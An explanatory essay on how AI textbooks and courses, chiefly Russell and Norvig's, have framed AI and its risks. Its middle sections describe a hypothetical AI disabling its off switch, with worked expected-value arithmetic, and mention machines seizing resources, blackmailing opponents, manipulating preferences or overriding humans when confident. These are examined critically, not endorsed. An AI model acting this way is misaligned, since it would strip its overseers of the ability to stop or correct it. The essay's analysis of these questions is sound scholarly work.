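# How introductory AI teaching has shaped public and official views of AI risk

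## The textbook ideas, and what it would take to show their influence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science in which researchers try to build machines that can do things that seem to require intelligence, such as learning, reasoning and making decisions. Students usually meet it in an introductory course, and since 1995 many of those courses have used the same book, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The book starts with a table of four approaches to defining AI, and most of the rest builds on one of them, the idea of a rational agent. Beginners also tend to hear of a progression from narrow AI through general AI to superintelligence, an idea whose history belongs with that of the popular explainers.

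The textbook ideas serve to organise a field of study. Over the same years, AI has become a subject of public worry and legislation, and the way people learn what AI is may affect what they think can go wrong with it. But many people worry about AI without having opened a textbook, and a student who can recite the four approaches may still have formed a view of the dangers from films or from using a chatbot. It is therefore necessary to set out carefully both the ideas and the kind of evidence that could show their influence.

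### The four approaches

Russell and Norvig sort definitions of AI by whether they concern thought or behaviour, and by whether they compare a machine with people or with an ideal standard, which they call rationality. On their account, a system is rational if it does the "right thing" given what it knows.

The two lines cross to form four cells, which the second and third editions fill with quotations from other people's books. The table below has one quotation from each cell: John Haugeland (1985) for thinking humanly, Elaine Rich and Kevin Knight (1991) for acting humanly, Eugene Charniak and Drew McDermott (1985) for thinking rationally, and David Poole and colleagues (1998) for acting rationally.

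| | Standard: people | Standard: ideal rationality |
|---|---|---|
| **Thought** | Thinking humanly: "machines with minds, in the full and literal sense" | Thinking rationally: "the study of mental faculties through the use of computational models" |
| **Behaviour** | Acting humanly: making computers do "things at which, at the moment, people are better" | Acting rationally: "the study of the design of intelligent agents" |

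Poole's sentence dates from 1998, so it cannot have appeared in the first edition. The labels also changed, for example from "Systems that think like humans" in the second edition to "Thinking Humanly" in the third. The fourth edition drops the quotations and describes the four combinations in a paragraph. These small differences help in tracing where a lecture slide came from.

Each approach has its own method. Acting humanly goes back to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a person sends written questions to a hidden respondent. A machine passes if the questioner cannot tell that it is a machine. Thinking humanly needs a theory of how people think, drawn from introspection, psychological experiments or brain imaging. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon took this approach in the early 1960s, when they wanted their General Problem Solver program to follow the same steps as a person solving the same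 problem, not just reach the correct answer. Thinking rationally follows the tradition of formal logic, which is hard to apply because facts about the world are seldom certain. Even when they are, a problem that logic can solve in principle may need more computing power than is available.

Russell and Norvig favor acting rationally. They point out that engineers got aircraft to fly once they stopped imitating birds, and they think the study of intelligence should likewise look for general principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* entry calls them "remarkably successful evangelists" for this view. The entry also reads the table as a list of four possible goals for the field. This reading is helpful because the table classifies what researchers are aiming at rather than how capable machines are, and it contains nothing about danger.

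### The rational agent

An agent, in the textbook's sense, is something that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A rational agent picks the action with the best expected result by a given measure. Lecture slides from UMass Amherst's *Making Simple Decisions* (2011) give the rule as a formula, which in slightly simpler notation is:

best action = the *a* that maximises Σₛ P(*s* | *a*, *e*) × U(*s*)

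Here *a* is an action, *e* is the evidence the agent has, and *s* is a possible outcome. P(*s* | *a*, *e*) is the probability of that outcome given the action and the evidence, and U(*s*), the utility, is a number that measures how good the outcome is. Under this rule, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total.

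Suppose an agent can either take a gamble with an 80% chance of 10 and a 20% chance of nothing, or accept a certain 7. The gamble scores 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, which is more than 7, so the agent gambles. A University of Minnesota lecture uses the same arithmetic for a fishing trip. Casting to the left has an 80% chance of catching a fish worth 100, and casting to the right has a 10% chance. Casting left is the better choice because it scores 80 and casting right scores 10.

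The agent's choice depends on U, even when its skill and knowledge stay the same. If losing the gamble counts as −10 instead of 0, the gamble's total falls to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, so the agent takes the certain 7. Or suppose that the 10 and the 7 are sums of money, that losing pays nothing, and that each extra unit of money matters less than the one before, with utility equal to the square root of the amount. Then the gamble's utility is about 2.53 and the certain sum's is about 2.65, so the agent again takes the certain sum.

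No one can build an agent that follows the rule perfectly in a complicated world, because the calculation is too long. The usual example is chess, where a procedure for flawless play is easy to write down but would take far too long to run. Russell's own answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is "bounded optimality", which means looking for the program that does best among all those a particular machine can run.

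In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig use the term "standard model" for the general pattern in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. If the earlier gamble, worth 8, also did damage worth 5 to a neighbour, and whoever wrote U forgot to include that damage, the agent would still compare 8 with 7 and accept it, although the gamble's true value would be 3. This harm requires no malice or consciousness, and not much intelligence. Russell and Norvig discuss this weakness of the standard model in their passages on risk.

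### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

The ladder instead classifies systems by how much they can do. Narrow AI performs one task or a limited range of tasks. General AI, usually called AGI (artificial general intelligence), matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence greatly exceeds people in almost all of them. This last definition is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's much-quoted wording, "any intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans", which appears in the collection of definitions in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025).

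The middle rung, AGI, is the hardest to define. The same collection includes Mark Gubrud's 1997 definition, which requires systems to rival the human brain in complexity and speed, and OpenAI's, which requires them to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". It also cites press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds a definition from expert surveys, in which a machine must carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, and another that uses ten cognitive domains, such as reasoning and memory, from the psychology of human intelligence. A system could meet some of these definitions and not others, so two people who both expect "AGI by 2030" may expect different things.

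Writers also disagree about which level today's systems have reached. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) explains the three levels in a box for newcomers and puts ChatGPT on the lowest, with Siri and Alexa. It presents this as the view of most experts and notes that some disagree. The placement is odd because ChatGPT can write code, draft contracts and discuss medieval history. Policy writers have largely avoided the problem by using another term. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) use "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, without claiming that they match people. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) tries to combine the two vocabularies by treating weaker and stronger grades of AGI as types of general-purpose AI.

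Part of the confusion comes from picturing AI systems on a ladder, which has only one dimension, when they differ in at least two. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe a scheme by Morris and colleagues that rates breadth and performance separately. A "Competent" system performs at the level of the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one at the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one above everyone. A system at any of these levels may be either narrow or general. The scheme classes AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that beat one of the world's best players in 2016, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". A single ladder would have to place it low for its breadth and high for its performance. The scheme may still be too coarse. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating breadth as a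 choice between "narrow" and "general", and propose five degrees of it.

The most careful recent treatment of the upper rungs comes from Google DeepMind. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, take AGI to be a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first such system to be superhuman at many of them already. For superintelligence they set the bar very high. They have in mind a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and that takes perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold do not qualify, since each is superhuman in one domain only. (Bengio and colleagues, as it happens, list the later AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI, because people can adapt it to many tasks in biology.)

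The ladder sorts systems by breadth and level of ability, while the four approaches sort definitions by aim, so learning one scheme does not teach a student the other. For example, AlphaGo and a program that imitates, step by step, how a person solves one kind of puzzle are equally narrow, but AlphaGo belongs under acting rationally and the puzzle program under thinking humanly.

They are partly related, though. Morris and colleagues judge a system by what it can do rather than by its internal process, which puts their version of the ladder in the behaviour row of Russell and Norvig's table. Genewein and colleagues go further and use the rational agent itself. They base their rungs on a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that defines intelligence as an agent's average performance across all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Each task is an environment with a reward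 to collect. On that measure, superintelligence is roughly a rational agent that has been made better and better at more and more things, so anyone who learns this version of the ladder also learns the idea of the rational agent.

### What people mean by AI risk

People who talk about AI risk may have very different harms in mind. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects existing lists of AI risks, and its 2026 version sorts 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks into seven domains. Slattery and colleagues found that writers often use one word for different problems. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to government surveillance.

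Several kinds of harm come up repeatedly. Discrimination is unequal treatment of people or groups, for example when a system works worse for some of them because of the data behind it. On job loss, Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that there was no effect on overall employment so far, but that demand for early-career workers had begun to fall in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. Misuse means using AI to do harm, for example through fraud, cyberattacks or weapons development. Accidents are unintended failures, such as flawed code or invented facts in a setting where they matter.

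Loss-of-control risk is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not want and that nobody can correct it. Bengio and colleagues describe systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and they classify such scenarios as malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, has a category for a milder problem, in which a system acts against its operators' or users' intent "in pursuit of an objective". These incidents can be quite small. Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, is defined by its scale and is not a sixth kind of cause. Either loss of control or misuse might lead to it.

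What a list of risks leaves out depends on how its makers defined its scope. Bengio and colleagues cover only "emerging" risks from the most capable general-purpose systems, and their chapter on risks has no separate section on discrimination, which comes first in Slattery and colleagues' taxonomy. This is a sensible division of labour among experts, but it is also a small example of framing, which means presenting a subject in a way that emphasises some features and omits others. Here, the framing comes partly from the definition of the kind of AI under discussion. Definitions may still matter less than the people who teach them suppose. Of the 74 documents in the Repository, 27 did not specify what type of AI they were about, which was the most common case, well ahead of the 13 about large language models and the four about AGI.

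### Contact, adoption and belief

The claim that a textbook idea shaped views of AI risk could mean that people encountered the idea, that they adopted its wording, or that their beliefs changed because of it. Each of these needs its own evidence.

Contact is the easiest to establish. In the preface to their second edition, Russell and Norvig write that more than 600 universities and colleges had adopted the first. A great many students therefore had the book on their reading lists, but the adoption figure does not show how many finished the opening chapter or whether lecturers skipped it to get to search algorithms.

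Showing that a text adopted an idea from a textbook requires a shared detail that is unlikely to occur twice by chance. Helmert and Keller (2020) provide an example in their slides for *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a course at the University of Basel. They tell students that AI has no generally accepted definition, contrast humanly with rationally and thinking with acting, and illustrate these contrasts with a 1978 quotation from Richard Bellman that also appears in Russell and Norvig's table. Two lecturers might think of the contrasts independently, but they are unlikely to choose the same Bellman quotation. The inference is much weaker when the shared wording is a common phrase. *Whose Risks Count?* describes a system acting "in pursuit of an objective", which sounds like the rational agent but is also ordinary English. Even conclusive evidence of copying shows only what someone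 wrote, since an official may copy a definition into a bill because it was readily available, without changing their opinions.

A change of belief is harder to show, because one has to know what the same people would have believed without the teaching. Suppose the share of a class that names loss of control as a serious risk rises from 40% to 55% during an AI course. Over the same months, it rises from 40% to 52% among similar students taking a different course, because AI is in the news. The AI course's effect is then about three points, but a before-and-after study with no comparison group would put it at 15. Students who sign up for AI courses also differ from those who do not, often in the very attitudes being measured. Ideally, researchers would therefore assign students to the course at random, then ask them again a year later to see whether any change had lasted. No known study has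 followed people in this way from an introductory course to their later views of AI risk.

The survey questions also have to be specific. If a student stopped worrying about jobs and started worrying about runaway machines, an item on "concern about AI" would record no change. It helps to predict the effect of each idea in advance. Students influenced by the idea of thinking humanly might picture the danger as a machine with feelings and grudges, while those influenced by the rational agent should picture a machine competently pursuing the wrong objective. The ladder could alarm students by making the top rung seem like a destination, or reassure them by making present systems seem "merely narrow". None of these ideas has an obvious link to discrimination, which a narrow system can produce, so if an AI course made students more worried about biased hiring software, another part of the course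 would be the more likely cause.

### Rival explanations

Films are the most familiar alternative source of public views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that popular stories, such as the television series *Westworld*, mostly explore the thinking-humanly corner of the table. Russell and Norvig champion the opposite corner, acting rationally, so if members of the public imagine AI risk as a conscious robot in revolt, the textbook is an unlikely source. But academic ideas may also reach people through films. According to the same entry, the Spielberg and Kubrick film *A.I.* partly explores Turing's suggestion that researchers build a "child machine" and let it learn.

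News events may also have shaped views of AI risk. AlphaGo's victory drew excited coverage around the world, which reached people who had studied AI and people who had not at about the same time. If news changed people's views, both groups should therefore show a jump at a particular date. The effect may also differ from place to place. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) examines how coverage of AI risks varies by country and political leaning. If people in two countries use the same textbook but fear different things, the textbook cannot explain the difference.

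Direct experience could also shape people's views of AI risk. Bengio and colleagues estimate that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, a much wider reach than 600 colleges. People can learn that AI is unreliable by catching a chatbot inventing a reference, or learn about its effect on jobs when their employer stops hiring junior writers. If such worries come from use, they should grow with use, regardless of what people have studied.

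Company leaders also tell the public what AI is, and they have a commercial interest in the answer. OpenAI's mission statement includes its definition of AGI. A journalist who writes of machines that outperform people at "most economically valuable work" is repeating that definition, not a textbook's. The fingerprint test can tell the two sources apart in this case, but not when company leaders and lecturers use the same word, such as "superintelligence".

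A last difficulty is that textbooks may reflect what people already think. In a conversation reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the AI researcher Jim Hendler described what happens when a teacher begins an introductory course by asking the class what AI is. Many students answer that it is about building intelligent creatures. Asked for examples, they name creatures ranging from simple organisms through insects and rodents to apes and people. When they describe the differences, they roughly reproduce the sequence of topics in every comprehensive AI textbook. If Hendler is right, students already think of minds as lying on a scale when they arrive, and a survey at the end of the course would find that belief even if the lecturer had never mentioned a scale.

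## What the textbooks themselves say about risk

Russell and Norvig have discussed the risks of AI in every edition of their textbook, but in the first three they put nearly all of that discussion in the last chapters. A student could learn how a rational agent works in Chapter 2 and finish the course without reading why such an agent might be dangerous. In the 2020 edition, they moved that explanation into the opening chapter, right after the four approaches to AI, and linked it to the definition of the field.

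### Four editions

The first edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) ends with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?" In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell recalls that the section raised possible good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions. The question goes back to David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which a young literary theorist causes dismay by asking a panel of famous theorists what follows if everyone agrees with them. Russell thought AI researchers were in the same position as the panel. In *Defining Intelligence* (2017), he describes the picture in 1994 as "fairly balanced". The benefits could be enormous, but success might mean mass unemployment, and people might struggle to control systems smarter than themselves. He did not yet have a good explanation of why people would fail to keep control. Both accounts are memories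 from more than twenty years later, but they fit the section's modest place in the book.

Russell and Norvig added a section on the ethical implications of AI to the last of the eight parts of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in its second edition (2003). In the preface, they allow about a week of lectures for each of the 27 chapters, so a class that took the chapters in order would have needed two semesters and reached the ethics section near the end of the second. Chapter 1 had sections on the definition of AI, its foundations, its history and the state of the art, but none on risk.

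The third edition (2009) keeps this layout. Page 12 mentions the singularity, the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence, and page 27 has a sentence about ensuring that advanced AI is "Friendly", but the main passage starts on page 1034, runs for about six pages and lists six risks. People might lose their jobs, have too much or too little leisure, or lose their sense of being unique. Someone might use AI for undesirable ends, and it might become unclear who is accountable for what AI systems do. Finally, the success of AI might mean the end of the human race. According to *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, each of the first five risks gets a paragraph or two and the last gets three and a half pages. Human extinction fills more than half of the section, but only about 0.3% of the book's main text. Discrimination is not among the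 six headings.

Russell and Norvig traced the danger of extinction to three sources. A system might misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system mistakenly detects an attack and launches a counterattack. Its designers might give it the wrong utility function. A system designed to minimise human suffering, for example, might kill everyone, because that would end all human suffering. Or its learning might lead to behaviour that nobody intended, which they considered the most serious possibility. They quoted the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and could therefore set off an "intelligence explosion". They also repeated an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a program asked to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an unproved conjecture in mathematics,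 takes over all the Earth's resources to build computers.

Much of this came from a debate that had begun outside mainstream AI. Russell remembers the people who worried about superhuman AI around 2010 as mostly outsiders. The passage draws heavily on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013), MIRI welcomed the "mainstream academic exposure" for its work. A student who later repeated Yudkowsky's arguments could therefore have learned them from the textbook or from Yudkowsky himself.

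The third edition already contains an objection to fixed objectives, in a summary of Yudkowsky's views a thousand pages into the book. Russell and Norvig write that if people had been able to build a very powerful agent in 1800 and had given it the morals of the time, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery. In the fourth edition (2020), they make the objection themselves at the start of the book.

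The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook opens by describing AI as an attempt to understand and build intelligent entities. According to Alex's reading notes, *Russell Norvig Chapter 01*, the fourth edition adds that these are machines that can work out how to act "effectively and safely" in new situations. It then covers the four approaches and the standard model. In the next section, "Beneficial machines", Russell and Norvig write that the standard model is "probably not the right model in the long run" because it requires people to specify the objective completely.

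Specifying the objective is easy for chess, because the rules define winning, but hard for a self-driving car. A car whose only goal is safety will never leave the garage, so someone has to decide how much risk a journey is worth, how much the car may annoy other drivers, and how sharply it may brake. A researcher who gets the objective wrong in a laboratory can reset the system and try again, but outside the laboratory the mistake has consequences, which get worse as the system becomes more intelligent. Even for chess, the objective is hard to specify if the machine can act beyond the board, because it might blackmail its opponent or take over other computers to gain processing power.

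A later section of the chapter covers risks and benefits. The investment firm BOND has quoted it in a slide presentation on AI, commenting that the views "still hold true". After the benefits, Russell and Norvig discuss autonomous weapons, surveillance, biased decisions, job losses, failures in safety-critical systems and cyberattacks, so the risks now include discrimination. They then turn to superintelligence. They compare people who build superhuman AI to the ancestors of today's gorillas, because gorillas now have almost no control over their own future. They compare a badly chosen objective to the wish of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then touched his food and his family. They argue that if machines did take control, the cause would be a design failure, because people design the machines.

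Russell and Norvig left most of the book unchanged, and they concede that almost all of its technical material belongs to the standard model, because almost all AI research does. Chapters 16, 18 and 22 present early results from a different approach, and Chapter 27 covers that approach's difficulties. A student therefore reads in the first chapter that fixed objectives are probably the wrong foundation, and then spends most of the course learning methods that optimise them.

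### Russell's case against the standard model

Russell changed his mind between the third and fourth editions. By 2013 he was convinced that the prospect of superhuman AI was possibly the most important question facing humanity. In *The Future of AI*, slides for a conference panel that year, he summed up the field's attitude as "the more intelligent, the better" and asked what would happen if the field succeeded.

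Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls the standard model "a mistake" and explains how researchers came to make it. When AI began in the 1940s and 1950s, they needed a definition of intelligence and borrowed the idea of rational action that philosophers and economists had developed for people. Aristotle had already said that we deliberate about means and not about ends. This does no harm for a person, whose ends are their own, but a machine built on the standard model gets its ends from whoever builds it. If those ends differ from what people really want, a machine that meets the definition perfectly will work against its makers, and a more capable one will do so more effectively.

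Russell therefore wants to redefine the field's aim as building machines that pursue people's objectives. These objectives are "in us, and not in the machines", so a machine can learn about them only from what people do, ask for and choose. Unlike the four approaches, this definition addresses whose goals a machine's actions serve.

Both the worry and the diagnosis predate Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook. Turing said in 1951 that machines would probably take control at some stage, and in 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Russell later added the claim that the fault lay in the definition he and Norvig had been teaching. He distinguished his argument from the Hollywood theory that machines will spontaneously become conscious and evil, which he dismissed as "just silly" in Scientific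 American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016).

### Why a machine might disable its off switch

In the same article, Russell gives the example of a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot has no survival instinct, but it cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch.

A calculation with the rule for rational agents makes this clearer. Suppose that completing a task is worth 10 to a machine and that any other outcome is worth 0. If the machine keeps running, it succeeds 90% of the time. Before it starts, however, a person may switch it off, with a probability of 0.4. If the machine leaves the switch alone, it gets to run with a probability of 0.6, and the expected value is:

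0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4

Now suppose that the machine can disable the switch at a cost of 1, in time or effort. It then runs for certain:

0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

A rational agent would therefore disable the switch. Running is worth 9 to the machine and disabling the switch subtracts 1, so the probability that the person presses it only has to exceed one in nine, or about 11%, for disabling it to be the better choice.

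The result depends on several assumptions. The machine's model of the world must include the switch and what it does, and the machine must be able to disable the switch. It must plan far enough ahead to compare disabling the switch with leaving it alone. Its objective must be fixed and must give no weight to obeying people or to leaving the switch intact. A spam filter does not meet these conditions, since it has no representation of being turned off.

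An obvious remedy is to add a penalty for touching the switch, but the size needed depends on how much the task is worth. In the example, any total penalty above 3.6 would be enough. If the task were worth 100, leaving the switch alone would be worth 54 and touching it would be worth 90 minus the penalty, so the machine would still touch it at a penalty of 4 or even 30. The designers would also have to penalise every other way of avoiding interruption, such as hiding from the person or talking them out of it, which would return them to the original problem of writing down everything that matters.

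### How uncertainty can reverse the preference

Russell proposes to leave the machine unsure of what people want. Suppose it is considering an act that is worth +10 to the person it works for with a probability of 0.6, and −10 otherwise. The machine does not know which, but the person does. If the machine acts regardless, the expected value is:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Alternatively, it can announce what it is about to do and leave the switch working. The person lets it go ahead if the act is good and switches it off if the act is bad, in which case the value is 0:

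0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine does better by deferring. The gain of 4 comes from the 40% chance that the person prevents a loss of 10.

The machine with the coffee learns nothing from a person who reaches for the switch, because its objective already settles what everything is worth. The uncertain machine treats the same movement as evidence that the act would do harm. Russell explains more technically in *If We Succeed* that one can always replace an uncertain objective with its average (2 in this example), but that this is a mistake if the machine can still find out more. He and his colleagues study such situations as "assistance games", in which a human knows the objective and a robot has to pursue it without knowing it at the start.

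In the fourth edition, Russell and Norvig write that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. In 2022 Russell wrote only that an uncertain robot's incentive is "nonnegative", so it may be zero. The weaker statement is the right one for a set-up this simple, because uncertainty creates a positive incentive only if the act might be bad enough for the person to stop it. If the act had a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth +2, the machine would be uncertain, but the person would never have a reason to press the switch, and acting and deferring would both be worth 6.8.

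The example also assumes that waiting for the person has no downside and that the person never makes a mistake. The table below drops the second assumption, so the person sometimes stops a good act or allows a bad one.

| Probability that the act is good | How often the person chooses wrongly | Value of acting regardless | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | never | 2 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 10% of the time | 2 | 5 |
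| 0.6 | 50% of the time | 2 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 10% of the time | 9 | 8.5 |

The machine does better to ignore a person whose choices are no better than chance. It also does better to ignore a fairly reliable person if it is 95% sure that the act is good. That may be sensible if the machine has good grounds for its confidence, but if it has misread what the person wants, it will override them in exactly the cases where they need the off switch.

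Russell acknowledges that a machine could misread what people want. If it watched someone lose at chess and assumed that they were perfectly rational, it might conclude that they wanted to lose. People's preferences also change over time, so a machine could make its task easier by nudging them towards preferences that it can satisfy. It is unclear what the machine should do when its actions affect several people who want different things. Even a complete solution would not stop someone else from building a machine without it.

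### Whether trained models fit the argument

All of this is about machines that maximise something, and today's AI systems may not. A language model has no built-in list of outcomes and their values. Its developers train it to predict text and then adjust it so that its answers score better. The result could be a large collection of habits that work well in familiar situations, with no single goal behind them. Such a model might let people switch it off because it has never learned to do anything else. Russell's earlier work on bounded optimality gives this objection some support. He says in *Defining Intelligence* that "we're never going to get anywhere" if AI is the field that builds utility-maximising agents.

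A machine does not have to be a perfect maximiser to have a reason to protect its off switch. It only has to foresee an interruption and tend to favour plans that get the task done. Developers could produce that tendency by accident if they reward a system for completing long tasks. This would be closer to what Russell and Norvig feared most in 2009, a system that learns unintended behaviour, than to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. A student who reads only the opening chapter of the fourth edition of their textbook could conclude that the whole danger lies in badly worded objectives.

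The reply succeeds, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Russell's claim that the standard model makes a future in which machines take control "almost inevitable". The arithmetic shows that a system with a fixed goal, enough foresight and the means to act would have a reason to resist being stopped. Finding out whether a given trained model has such a goal, or anything close to it, requires experiments on that model.

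### Other textbooks

Russell says that almost the whole field has worked within the standard model. Sweeney (2003), in *That's AI?*, had earlier surveyed the references in leading AI textbooks and classed 987 of 996 as concerned with "prescribing ideal mathematical behaviors into computers", which corresponds roughly to Russell and Norvig's two rational approaches. Only 27 directly matched what Sweeney calls the most common expectation of AI, that it is about building machines that behave like humans. The two groups must overlap, since they add up to more than 996. The survey counted cited works, not pages or lectures, and a paper on logical inference would fall on the rational side without having anything to do with maximising utility, so the result does not show that 99% of AI research was about rational agents in the strict sense. It does suggest that people who opened a textbook expecting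 to read about artificial humans mostly found work on ideal mathematical behaviour instead.

Other textbooks teach the rational agent with less warning about risk. David Poole and Alan Mackworth also build their *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* around agents. Its first chapter includes *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence*, which goes from Hobbes to large language models by way of planning under uncertainty and makes its own comparison with aircraft, but does not mention risk. Social questions wait until the next-to-last chapter of the third edition. In their slides for the final chapter, *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 19.4*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) begin with a 1958 newspaper report that the US Navy expected an early neural network to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. They use the report to warn that prediction is perilous. A student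 could reasonably conclude that forecasts of superintelligence deserve suspicion.

Textbooks on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, start from the methods and give much less space to agents. *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, has 20 chapters, none about risk or ethics. Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) covers similar ground but ends with a chapter on ethics, which begins with value alignment. Its introduction also briefly mentions existential risk, alongside bias, weapons and the concentration of power. Deep learning moved into everyday products in the seven years between these books, so the difference may reflect the times as much as the authors.

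Dan Hendrycks reverses the usual order in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), covering catastrophic risks in the first chapter and explaining what AI is in the second. The first chapter has about 11 pages on "rogue AIs", about 14 on races between armies and between companies, and about nine on accidents and other failures in the organisations that build AI. A student who started with this book would learn that an AI with the wrong goal is only one possible cause of catastrophe, and that some catastrophes could happen even when the AI does exactly what its owners want.

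### The books as evidence

The textbooks show what material on risk was available, but whether readers saw it depended largely on how they used the book. The third edition discusses human extinction on page 1034, and the fourth presents the case against fixed objectives in its first few pages. A commenter on the 2011 LessWrong post advised people outside the field to read the first two chapters of the third edition, skim the technical parts and then read the last two chapters, which would bring them to the passage on extinction. A computing student with a single term for search, logic and probability might never have reached it.

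A lecturer could also replace the textbook's treatment of risk with other material. In *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses*, Burton, Koenig and colleagues (2017) offer instructors case studies based on fiction, including one on Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. They judge the singularity "likely to be a low-probability problem" compared with the others they discuss, such as job losses and killer robots, though with extremely high stakes. A class that used both the third edition and this guide would have seen two quite different estimates of how much attention the same danger deserves.

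A textbook's contents are not a reliable guide to its authors' views. *Deep Learning* has no chapter on risk, yet its co-author Bengio later praised Russell's *Human Compatible* for addressing machines "that do what we ask but not what we really intend", and then led the *International AI Safety Report*. Russell did not speak for his profession either. In a Financial Times column reprinted in the NZ Herald, John Thornhill called him "something of an outlier in the AI community" for raising such alarms. Lecturers who disagreed with Russell about the standard model could still assign his textbook and skip the first chapter.

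## How university courses repeat the textbook

A student can learn Russell and Norvig's ideas without opening their book, because lecturers copy parts of the opening chapter onto their slides. In a handful of public courses from 2015 to 2026, several lecturers kept the rational agent and the four approaches to AI but put very little about risk on their slides.

### How many universities use the book

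Russell and Norvig wrote in 2003 that more than 600 universities and colleges had adopted their textbook. MIRI (2013) put the number at 1,200, and Munk Debates' biography of Russell, *Stuart Russell*, puts it at 1,500 in 135 countries. The figure has only gone up, so it is probably a running total that includes universities that have since dropped the book. It also counts each university equally, regardless of how many AI students it has.

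Open Syllabus, a non-profit research organisation, has collected 21 million syllabuses in English from 140 countries, mostly by crawling university websites, and uses software to identify the titles they mention. A book counts once for each syllabus it appears on, even if the lecturer only suggests it as extra reading. In a copy of the rankings that a blogger posted as *100 Books University Students Read Around the World* (2025), Russell and Norvig's textbook ranks 24th among books in all subjects, with 6,668 appearances, and Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* ranks 20th, with 7,225.

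The blogger's copy may be out of date, because it ranks James Stewart's *Calculus* first, while Open Syllabus now ranks a manual for writers of term papers first. It is also impossible to work out the true number of courses from the count. Open Syllabus estimates that it covers about 6% of recent US courses, but it does not know how representative they are or how many students took them.

A syllabus may also list a book that had little to do with the teaching. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026), an instructor's account of a class of 46 at the University of Washington Bothell, warns that a listed text "is not evidence that it shaped the course". The class had a textbook "on paper", but the teaching relied on programming projects, exercises and the instructor's own materials.

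### Berkeley's slides and their copies

The Bothell projects, in which students write programs that play the video game Pac-Man, come from CS 188, the introductory AI course at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell is a professor there, but other people wrote the slides. In the first lecture from fall 2021, Dragan and Abbeel (2021) reduce the four approaches to a grid without quotations. They then define rational as "maximally achieving pre-defined goals", which is the standard model, and suggest that "Computational Rationality" would be a better title for the course. "Maximize Your Expected Utility" fills five consecutive slides and appears again at the end of the lecture. A year earlier, Russell and Norvig had written in the fourth edition of their textbook that this model was probably wrong in the long run.

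Dragan and Abbeel include risk in the lecture's outline, promising to discuss what "should we and shouldn't we worry about" and what anyone can do about it, but no later slide has any text on the subject. They may well have discussed it aloud, since some of the slides have hardly any words and both lecturers had worked with Russell on the off-switch problem. A lecturer elsewhere who downloads the slides will find only the outline's mention of it.

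Many lecturers download the Berkeley slides. A 2015 copy at UT Austin has the same grid, followed by "Our focus here: rational agents" and the remark that rationality is "Entirely dependent on goals!" Zhu modified the slides for *CS343*, a 2023 course at Austin, and told students that it was "NOT a current events class". In spring 2026, Jamshidi (2026) still credited Berkeley for some of the slides in the first lecture of *CSCE 580* at the University of South Carolina. This reuse makes it hard to say how many lecturers independently decided to teach AI through rational agents, because some may have used the slides just to save time.

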